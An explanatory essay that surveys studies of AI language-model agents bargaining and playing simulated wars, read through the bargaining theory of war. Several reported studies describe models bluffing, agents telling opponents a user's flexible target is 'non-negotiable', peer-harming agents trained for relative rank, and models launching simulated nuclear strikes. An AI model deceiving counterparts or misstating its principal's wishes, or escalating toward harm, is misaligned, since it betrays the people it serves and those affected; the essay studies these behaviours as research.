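One such difference is which company made the model. When models faced copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Buyers got 91% with Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the test. The equilibrium division depends on the payoffs, the rates of delay and the order of moves, so the theory doesn't explain these differences. They persisted when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, so persuasive language can't be the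 whole explanation.

A model's results against a copy of itself are a poor guide to its results against other models. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost equally with its copy, but against the other two leading models it got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. When models from two companies switched roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. An opponent could adjust for such habits if it knew which model it faced, much as A could make a safe demand if it knew B's cost of fighting.

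An AI agent's owner can also choose how patient the prompt makes it, an option people don't have when they bargain for themselves. In Rubinstein's game, a side always does better if its opponent believes it is more patient. But when each round of delay actually reduced payoffs by 10%, five of the nine models did better as buyers, on average, if the prompt made them less patient than that. The theory would therefore have been a bad guide to instructing those five as buyers.

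### Haggling when a deal may be impossible

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament closer to the setting of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. A buyer and a seller haggled over the price of an item for up to ten rounds, and neither knew the other's limit or whether a deal was possible. Five leading models from 2025 played both roles against each other and themselves in 15,000 negotiations. A deal was possible for 400 of the 600 items. Nobody has worked out this game's equilibrium, so the paper compares the models only with each other. The prompts also included tactical advice, such as opening with an aggressive offer.

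When a deal was possible, the models closed 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. OpenAI's o3 closed the most deals and won the largest share of the surplus in both roles (77% as a seller and 47% as a buyer). As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price faster than any of them. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than the rest.

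In the basic model of war, A has to choose between a larger share and a lower risk of fighting. o3 mostly avoided this trade-off because a refusal did not end the talks, so it could start with a high demand, learn from the reply and then lower it. This resembles Fey and Ramsay's argument that A would make a better offer after a refusal if the model allowed a second offer. The habit of starting high would be dangerous in a crisis where the first refusal might lead to fighting.

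Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, but it got only 24% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals.

When no deal was possible, the models usually walked away, which was the right choice. Most failures were sellers accepting a price below their own limit. GPT-4.1 did this in 2.3% of such negotiations overall but in 11.5% of those against o3. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 1.9% and 9.5%. o3 never did it as a seller. A model can therefore have a low average error rate and still have a weakness that a strong opponent will exploit.

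### Two kinds of training with opposite effects

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then trained with reinforcement learning by bargaining against GPT-4.1.

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. It roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most conditions, but it usually reduced the number of deals. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97% of possible deals before training and 49% after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 99%, and the share per deal fell back to its original level of about 40%. After both stages, the models were within about two percentage points of where they began on most measures.

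Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the two stages have competing aims because of the scoring. A deal could earn points, while walking away always earned zero for that part of the score. For the larger model as a seller, however, closing more deals made sense. After both stages, it earned about 40% of the available surplus per negotiation, counting failed negotiations as zero. To match that while closing only 49% of deals, it would have needed about 81% of the surplus from each deal, but after imitation it got between 51% and 68%.

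The scoring had a clearer flaw when no deal was possible. Accepting a loss earned zero for that part of the score, the same as walking away, so the models had little reason to avoid losses. As a seller against o3-mini, the smaller model accepted a loss in 4% of these cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Training can bring agents closer to the theory only if the score matches the payoffs the theory assumes.

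### Playing against a known opponent

An opponent's mistakes can hide or exaggerate an agent's own. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 13 models haggle with a simulated trader. The researchers set the trader's rules and secret limit, so they could calculate the best possible strategy against it. This standard differs from equilibrium because the trader does not itself play optimally.

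The twelve leading models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible, and almost never when it was not. Yet they earned only 57% to 77% as much as the best strategy. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, earned 22%, while a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining margin with each offer earned 43%. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6.

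The leading models' estimates of the trader's limit, urgency and toughness did not improve over ten rounds of offers. Giving Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best strategy, so it lost more through its choices while it was still uncertain than through poor inference.

All 13 models also earned less when the trader's messages contained honest clues about its attitude. The difference was small, and for four models it could be due to chance. But a rational agent facing this trader could ignore any clue that didn't help it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and pressure made them erratic.

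### Which kind of fit?

In these results, models behave as the theory predicts in some respects but not others. The best models almost always agree when they should, choose nearly the right quantities and respect their limits, while weaker models do worse on all three. More capable models are not reliably closer to the equilibrium in when they agree or how they divide the surplus.

AI agents can also reach the outcome the theory predicts without behaving as it predicts, so outcomes alone don't show whether they follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two models bid in an auction designed so that bidding one's true valuation is best whatever the others do. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one trial, though it usually came close. In every trial, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most.

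The evidence is less favourable to the claim that the theory's list of causes is complete. In Liang and Xu's game, leaving aside losses from delay, the models missed 4.6% of the surplus. The buyer's secret cannot explain this, because perfect bargainers would have lost almost nothing despite it. Badly chosen terms account for 2.9 percentage points of the loss, failed talks for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6. These are mistakes, which are not on the theory's list. The strongest models rarely make them, so the list should come closer to being complete as models improve. The extra rounds of bargaining are harder to classify, because delay can be a mistake, a hard bargainer's tactic or, as in the theory of strikes, a way to prove a claim.

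The models' written reasoning offers some evidence that the theory explains how they bargain. Liang and Xu used another model to classify this reasoning and found that buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand in about 14% of their turns, while buyers with low demand often tried to prove it. The theory predicts both behaviours. It also predicts that impatient buyers will pretend most often, but they did so least often, so the models responded to the incentive to mislead but not in proportion to its strength.

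### From trade to war

Trade closely resembles the version of the basic model of war in which only B's cost of fighting is secret. A is in effect selling peace to B, and the most B will concede, 0.7 or 0.9, works like the highest price a buyer will pay. Evidence on haggling is therefore relevant to wars that start because one side misjudged how much the other would concede.

These trading tests are less relevant to secrets about strength. If B is secretly strong, A's own prospects in a war are worse, whereas a buyer's private valuation of a car doesn't change what the car is worth to the seller. None of the tests checks whether models draw Fey and Ramsay's inference from an opponent's readiness to fight.

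Trade experiments also leave out force. A buyer who dislikes the price can't seize the goods, and both sides earn zero if they fail to agree, so refusing a deal costs only the profit on that deal. The experimenter enforces every contract, which rules out commitment problems. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varies how good each side's alternative to a deal is and how urgently each side needs a deal, but its agents negotiate the sale of a house. The agents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* could attack each other but couldn't offer a settlement.

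In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), pairs drawn from 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, fought over a small map on which each could see only part of the other's forces. They could attack with tanks, build a nuclear bomb, send messages, or propose a ceasefire, peace or surrender. Of 54 matches, 46 ended in a nuclear strike. The models accepted 1 of 14 peace offers, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums.

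The scoring gave the models good reason to fight, which makes these numbers less alarming. A win was worth 3 points, a loss nothing, and peace 1 point to each side. Peace was therefore better than fighting only for a side whose chance of winning was below one-third. Two sides with accurate beliefs can't both be below one-third unless they might destroy each other, and mutual destruction never happened. War didn't lower the two sides' combined score, so there was normally no bargaining range, and the theory predicts that the models would refuse peace. Surrendering to an ultimatum earned half a point, so a side should have accepted one if its chance of winning was below one-sixth, but it often couldn't see enough of the map to know whether it was.

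Ceasefires had a commitment problem. They banned ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch if the attacker used more uranium, so neither side could credibly promise not to prepare one during the pause.

In the only match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium a bomb required and would launch unless they agreed to a draw. It actually had 24, and GLM 5.2 had 11. GLM 5.2 found the threat credible and accepted, which was sensible because it was probably about to lose. DeepSeek V4 Pro's offer is harder to explain, since it was one unit short of a bomb and settled for 1 point when it could probably have had 3.

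## Does training leave habits that the theory has no place for?

Neither the scoring nor any bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list explains why DeepSeek V4 Pro settled for a draw. One odd choice proves little, but it illustrates the most serious objection to the claim that the theory will fit AI agents better than it fits humans, which is that AI agents may lack human failings but have others of their own.

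A trained disposition is a lasting tendency that a model acquires in training and that its stated goal does not explain. For example, a purchasing agent might raise its offer whenever a seller sounds upset, although its only instruction is to pay as little as possible. The argument that the theory fits AI agents better depends on training to remove habits that lower an agent's score. But training can also reward a habit that makes conflict more likely, copy one from human behavior, or leave one in place because it never came up during training.

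### How competition can reward spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. It may want to harm everyone, members of a particular group, or only those it believes have wronged it. An agent that punishes a cheat only to deter more cheating is not spiteful, though it may behave in the same way.

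Ranking agents against each other is the clearest way to encourage spite. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which a player can sometimes secretly make its opponent lose 100 points, without losing any itself. A player who cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about its rank may overtake the opponent, and would even give up a few points for the chance. The incentive is strongest with two players and generally weakens as the number of players grows. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an evolutionary model, where spite became rarer in larger populations when selection was strong.

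The bargaining range in the basic model shrinks if A and B are spiteful, meaning that each subtracts some fraction of the other's payoff from its own.

| Fraction of the other's payoff that each side subtracts | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row shows the earlier case in which developers rewarded each agent for its lead over the other. If each side cares more about the other's loss than about its own gain, no settlement is better for both than war.

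Spite also makes risky demands more attractive. In the earlier example, where only B knew its cost of fighting, A gained from demanding 0.9 instead of 0.7 if the chance that B had a low cost was below 50%. If A subtracts half of B's payoff from its own, it gains from the higher demand whenever that chance is below 60%. At 55%, spite would therefore lead A to abandon the safe demand of 0.7 and accept a 55% risk of war.

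Training could favour spite even if developers score each agent only on its own results. Suppose B makes the final offer and knows what A will accept. A gets 0.50 if it cares only about its own payoff, and 0.57 if it values each outcome at its own payoff minus half of B's. Macé and colleagues describe spite as a commitment device, because others concede more to an agent they believe will bear the costs of a fight.

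There is little direct evidence that current training produces spite. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on zero-sum games, and the reasoning skills they learned carried over to other tasks. A taste for beating opponents might carry over too, but that is speculation. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models for envy of a peer and found it in some settings but not others. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents rewarded for outdoing a peer were more than willing, when losing, to take permitted actions that harmed the peer, although nobody had told them to misbehave. They were pursuing their assigned objective, so their behaviour is not evidence of a lasting wish to harm.

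Developers could reduce the pressure towards spite by scoring agents on their own results and using fewer purely competitive games. Oesterheld suggests splitting a tournament into two groups, so that players face only members of the other group and are ranked within their own. Harming an opponent then can't improve a player's rank, though each player meets only about half as many opponents. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that rivals might offer worse deals to an agent they know is less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know the agent's preferences.

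### Copied grudges and untested punishments

A model trained to imitate people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them may learn to value retaliation for its own sake. It could also mistake a human error for a preference. For example, negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, and Clifton warns that an AI could interpret the resulting behaviour as spite.

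Macé and colleagues explain how training could fail to correct unforgivingness, the preference Clifton described for endless punishment over a lesser settlement. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would answer any cheating with permanent retaliation. If the threat works, nobody cheats and nobody retaliates, so training never penalises excessive retaliation. The first misunderstanding after deployment could then start a feud of a kind their developers never saw in testing.

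Teo observed small Qwen models in a game where players could pay to punish each other, and their punishments did not look like revenge. The punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. Some models punished whoever's contribution stood out most, from the first round and regardless of what had happened. This behavior would be harder to predict than a grudge, because it serves neither deterrence nor revenge.

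### Agents that concede too much

Training can also make an agent too willing to concede. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* argues that training on their ratings gives an agent a reason to concede too early. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model often gave away too much after meeting resistance. Training it to imitate example negotiations raised its over-concession rate to 29.4%, while reinforcement learning made it hold firmer.

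Bergemann and colleagues found the reverse. Imitation made their models tougher, and reinforcement learning made them more willing to settle. The effect therefore seems to depend on the examples and the scoring rather than on the type of training.

Training a model on the results of its negotiations can make it much harder to manipulate. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a Qwen3 model bought goods from a seller that pleaded desperately for a higher price. The model's average reward rose from −0.02 before training to 0.70 afterwards. But *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training bargainers only to maximise their own gains made them more deceptive, although the training did not directly reward deception. When the two sides trained together, the outcome was one-sided and wasted much of the possible gain from trade.

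An agent that concedes too much makes war less likely but gets its principal a worse deal. Suppose A will accept 0.4 of the prize, although war is worth 0.5 to its principal. The bargaining range widens from 0.5–0.7 to 0.4–0.7, so B can demand more without provoking war. An observer who inferred A's cost of fighting from what it accepts would put it at 0.2, when it is 0.1.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

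The most widely reported evidence of warlike habits comes from the nuclear crisis simulation by Payne, of King's College London. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

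In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced their intentions. They then chose one of 30 actions, described only in words, and their choice could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with the first use of a nuclear weapon against a military target at 450.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes became less violent, but without conceding anything. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. De-escalation followed only 27% of threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y".

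Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 without one, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward. With one it was 900, between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and used a nuclear weapon.

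GPT-5.2's opponents often failed to predict its escalation. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory on the eleventh turn of twelve, and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 also usually expected its opponents to be more restrained than they were.

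A bargaining theorist would have been less surprised, because a side that is behind with one turn left has little to lose by escalating, and both sides knew the deadline. The opponents seem to have relied too much on GPT-5.2's past behaviour and too little on its incentives.

Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that yields under enough pressure, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, GPT-5.2 lost the games without a deadline because of restraint it learned in training. Its escalation under a deadline is closer to what the theory would predict for an agent that wants to win.

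### Did the game leave any reason to concede?

The rules partly explain the absence of concessions. In each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the other side lost the same amount. A large enough lead won the game. Neither side could end the game with a settlement, so a side that made a concession gave up territory and got nothing in return.

The descriptions of the crises also discouraged backing down. According to one, allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and according to another, the side that struck first would probably survive. As in *Age of LLM*, there was normally no bargaining range, so the theory predicts that neither side would concede. Payne suggests that training may make surrender hard to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either could be true, but the rules are enough to explain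 why the models didn't concede.

Other features of the study call for caution too:

- Six games per pair of models, spread over different crises, are too few to establish how a model behaves in any one of them. Payne says that some findings lack robust statistical support.
- The games with deadlines also had different stories. They included a threat to overthrow the government and a contest for minerals in which the winner took everything. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.
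- Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would replace it with a more aggressive one. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, at 950 and 725, into all-out nuclear war. Only one of the three all-out wars, started by Gemini, was deliberate.

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents. It objects that they could only make an action more aggressive, and that Payne included them in his totals of what each model did. This criticism seems fair for claims about how far GPT-5.2 would choose to escalate. It matters less for claims about the effect of the deadline, since GPT-5.2's own choices of 950 and 725 were already extreme.

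### Do other studies find the same habits?

Two studies from 2024 began this line of research with models that are now obsolete. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, in simulated international conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and that a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China.

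A more recent wargame suggests that the goals given to the players may explain much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. The researchers ran each version only a few times. The players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference from Payne's study mattered.

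Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. It could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

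Each of the eight models chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58% of the time, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

These results agree only partly with Payne's. In both studies, models readily made nuclear threats, but the models in the benchmark were far less willing to carry them out. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the benchmark's percentages are shares of answers. According to the forum post, nuclear use made up at most 11% of any model's actions in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues also asked isolated questions, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent for many turns and gained territory by escalating.

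Both studies included GPT-5.2, and pressure made it more aggressive in both. In the benchmark, adding a statement that the state's survival was at stake and a mention of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear threats and strikes by 4.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase, at 8.3 points. These effects are small compared with the change Payne observed under a deadline.

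The escalation questions can't show that models refuse to concede, because none of the options was a concession. But Jensen and colleagues also repeated a few of the arms control questions with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 14 of their 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. So at least some models will suggest a deal when the task allows it.

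### Can the theory absorb these habits?

The theory doesn't specify what the parties want, so an unusual preference doesn't refute it. Spite changes the numbers in the basic model but not the method of solving it. The model can represent GPT-5.2's restraint as a high cost of fighting. If B's cost is 0.3, B will let A have up to 0.9 of the prize, and an opponent who knows this will demand 0.9. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents similarly learned that they could press it at little risk.

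Now suppose a deadline lowers B's cost to 0.1. The same demand of 0.9 leads to war, but an opponent who understands the effect of deadlines can avoid war by demanding 0.7. So a disposition that changes with circumstances can still fit the theory if it changes in a regular way that the theorist knows.

The theory can also handle some randomness. In the benchmark, only 43% of escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs, and 24% got both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If an agent rejects a particular offer three times in ten, its opponent faces the same gamble that A faced when there was a 30% chance that B's cost was low.

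Changes in wording are a more serious problem. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models play a country that could win a contest over a resource by launching a nuclear strike, and changed only the language of the prompt. As Jensen and colleagues report, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The possible outcomes were the same in both languages, so no single ranking of outcomes can explain both sets of answers. A theorist could count a victory described in Japanese as a different outcome from one described in English, but a theory that allowed this would fit any behaviour, which was Bales's objection to some claims about utility functions.

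Even a stable habit may not carry over from one kind of decision to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. An opponent who used its behavior in crises to predict its decisions on treaties would have predicted poorly. The models' answers also depended on which country they advised. On average, they chose nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This variation may be easier to fit into the theory, since countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them.

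### When both sides share a habit

Two rivals could easily end up using copies of the same model, or models from the same developer, and such models can have similar habits. In Liang and Xu's trading experiments, for example, which developer made the models affected how they divided the gains.

Similar habits can help agents reach a settlement. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family were better at making matching choices without communicating. In the basic model, both sides prefer any split between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, but they still have to agree on one. Two copies of a model that both see 0.6 as the natural choice could settle immediately.

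But some situations require the parties to act differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of models that gave similar answers by default kept doing so even when rewarded for giving different ones. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver goes straight one time in ten in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy. They crash in 1% of games if they choose independently, but in 10% if they are copies that always make the same choice.

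Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone. Using different models from one developer may not help much. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of Claude Opus jointly misread a teammate in 9.0% of cases in one test, compared with 7.5% for four different Claude models. A government that asks several such models for advice may therefore mistake a repeated error for a consensus.

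A shared mistake about the odds of winning need not lead to war. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6 but both sides believe it is 0.8, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will insist on at least 0.7 of the prize and B will concede up to 0.9, so they can still settle, though on terms too generous to A. A shared mistake about each other's behaviour is more dangerous, because if each side expects the other to back down, neither will.

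Payne had each of three models play one game against a copy of itself, and the games ended very differently. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 found each other's threats credible, but both kept escalating, and one had won by the seventh turn.

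## Is an AI agent a single actor, and whose interests does it serve?

The bargaining theory treats each side as a unitary actor, but what people call "an agent" is often a team. An AI agent also usually acts for someone else, who may not bear all the losses from a conflict. Two agents running the same model can still be separate parties, as the contest between the two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 showed.

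### When the decider keeps the gains and others pay

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A general who would keep 10% of any conquest but owns 2% of the country's wealth has a bias of 5.

A simple version of this idea can be added to the basic model, where A wins with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose each side's decision-maker has a share of the prize, whether won or negotiated, that is five times their share of the costs. Each decision-maker then faces a cost of 0.02 relative to the prize. A's will accept at least 0.58 and B's will concede up to 0.62, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62.

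The bargaining range still exists as long as the deciders bear some of the costs of war, unless they gain something from war that they would not gain from a settlement. If fighting would also bring each decider a promotion worth 0.05 of the prize, A's decider would insist on at least 0.63 and B's would concede no more than 0.57, so no settlement would satisfy both.

In Jackson and Morelli's model, bias can rule out a settlement without any separate reward, because a biased leader gives conquests more weight than losses. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to lose 10 by fighting and would pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the 40 he could win as 120, so he expects to gain 30 by fighting (half of 120, minus half of 40,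 minus 10). He will accept a payment of 10 instead, because he counts that as 30. But if both leaders have a bias of 3, each demands a payment from the other and war is unavoidable.

Two unbiased leaders can always avoid war in this model if they can make payments and binding agreements. In *The Reasons for Wars* (2009), Jackson and Morelli therefore add conflicts of interest between leaders and their countries to Fearon's list of causes. They still call the explanation rationalist, because each leader does what is best for himself.

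An AI agent normally owns nothing, so its bias comes from its training and instructions. A firm might tell its agent to get the best price without mentioning the legal fees or lost business that a failed negotiation would bring. An agent that gave those costs a fifth of their true weight would behave like the deciders in the simple version above. If both agents ignored the costs entirely, the bargaining range would shrink to the single point 0.6, and a slight disagreement about the odds could leave no deal that both would accept.

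The person who writes the instructions may be biased too. A purchasing manager's bonus might depend on the price, while another department pays for any delay. A perfectly loyal agent would then serve the manager rather than the firm. Agents may also serve the developer, the platform or its advertisers, which Stocker and Lehr call "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). A platform that earned a fee on every sale would have reason to supply agents that settle too easily. Those agents would rarely end up in conflict, but their users would get worse terms.

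### Why a principal might want a tougher agent

Bias in a negotiator can be deliberate. In the example with wealth of 100, the table shows what ordinary citizens of each country gain or lose on average, depending on the leaders they choose.

| | B's leader is unbiased | B's leader has a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's leader is unbiased** | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B +10 |
| **A's leader has a bias of 3** | A +10, B −10 | A −10, B −10 |

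If B's leader is unbiased, A's citizens gain by choosing a biased one. If A already has a biased leader, B's citizens gain nothing by choosing one too, because they lose 10 either way. Jackson and Morelli find that there is always an equilibrium without war, in which at least one side has a biased leader. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in office for a long time, and concludes that a country that can choose its leader will always choose one biased towards war.

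The danger grows when countries have to choose their leaders before they know what is at stake. Suppose the winner will take either 40 or 60, and A chooses its leader first. A leader with a bias of 3 gets a payment of 10 if the amount is 40 but starts a war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 always avoids war but gets only 5 if the amount is 40. A's citizens do better with the more biased leader if the chance of 40 is above 80%. If that chance is 90%, they would accept a 10% risk of war, much as A did when it demanded 0.9 of the prize.

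A principal can also gain by sending a negotiator who has no power to concede, a tactic that Schelling analysed in a 1956 essay. Suppose A's agent cannot accept less than 0.68 of the prize, and B knows it. B will agree, because the remaining 0.32 is better than the 0.3 it expects from war. But if B has also sent an agent that cannot give A more than 0.52, the two commitments are incompatible and A and B will fight, even though the principals may both have acted rationally.

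Principals can choose an AI agent's character much more precisely than voters can choose a leader's. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps, and notes that the agent can keep them steady over many negotiations. If every principal uses this control to get an advantage, all of them may lose. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of agents as a game between principals and show that its equilibria can harm everyone. They propose using mediators to change the incentives.

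Schelling's tactic works only if the other side believes that the agent cannot concede, and AI agents sometimes claim this falsely. Pan, Lyu and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). In half of them, one agent could consult a simulated user while it negotiated, and in the other half the agents had only a written description of what their users wanted.

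Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 2.9% of negotiations without a user and 17.4% of those with one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". The tactic had almost no relation to how well an agent did. If such false claims are common, opponents have good reason to ignore true ones too, and an agent that really cannot concede may end up in a conflict its principal expected to avoid.

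### What people pass on to their agents

Delegating to AI might make bargaining more uniform, since many people would be using the same few models. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) tested this in *Agentic Interactions* by having people bargain over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Some participants wrote instructions for an AI agent to negotiate for them, once as the buyer and once as the seller. They could run practice negotiations before submitting their instructions. Others bargained in person, without agents.

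Each participant's bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 their agents won, so all participants had the same goal. Yet results varied at least as much in negotiations between AI agents as in negotiations between people. The agents had no information about the participants' characteristics, but participants' gender and personality helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text such as a prompt, explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

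*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". An agent that maximises exactly what its prompt describes might still serve its principal badly if the prompt misdescribes the principal's goal. This is a problem for anyone who applies the bargaining theory to the principals, because the theory could predict the agent's demands from its instructions but not from what the principal wants.

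A larger experiment shows how much instructions can matter when the model stays the same. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent played both roles in a tournament and had no information about whose agent it faced beyond what came up in the talks. The published version covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, according to Liang and Xu. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Their scores depended on how much value they won, how much value the two sides created together, what impression they made and how few messages they needed.

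Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at winning value for themselves. Dominant agents tended to have longer conversations, and long conversations often ended without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it also struggled to win value for itself.

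This is a warning to principals who want a tougher agent. Jackson and Morelli assume that an unbiased leader will pay whenever paying is better than war, but some of these agents left the negotiation instead. The evidence is limited because GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and the scoring rewarded a good impression. Each side in the chair sale could also trade elsewhere, so it lost little by leaving. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A weak state facing a strong one is often in that position.

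Another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing the offers they planned to make, including their best and final one. An agent that falls for this gives away its principal's private information. In the basic model, such a leak would remove the risk of war, because A would know whether to demand 0.7 or 0.9. B would also get no more than war was worth to it.

### Agents that mislead their own users

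Many principals will want to approve a deal before their agent accepts it, which gives the party two decision-makers who know different things. Pan and colleagues ran negotiations in which the user knew what each outcome was worth but could not see the messages between the agents. The agent could see them but had to ask the user about preferences.

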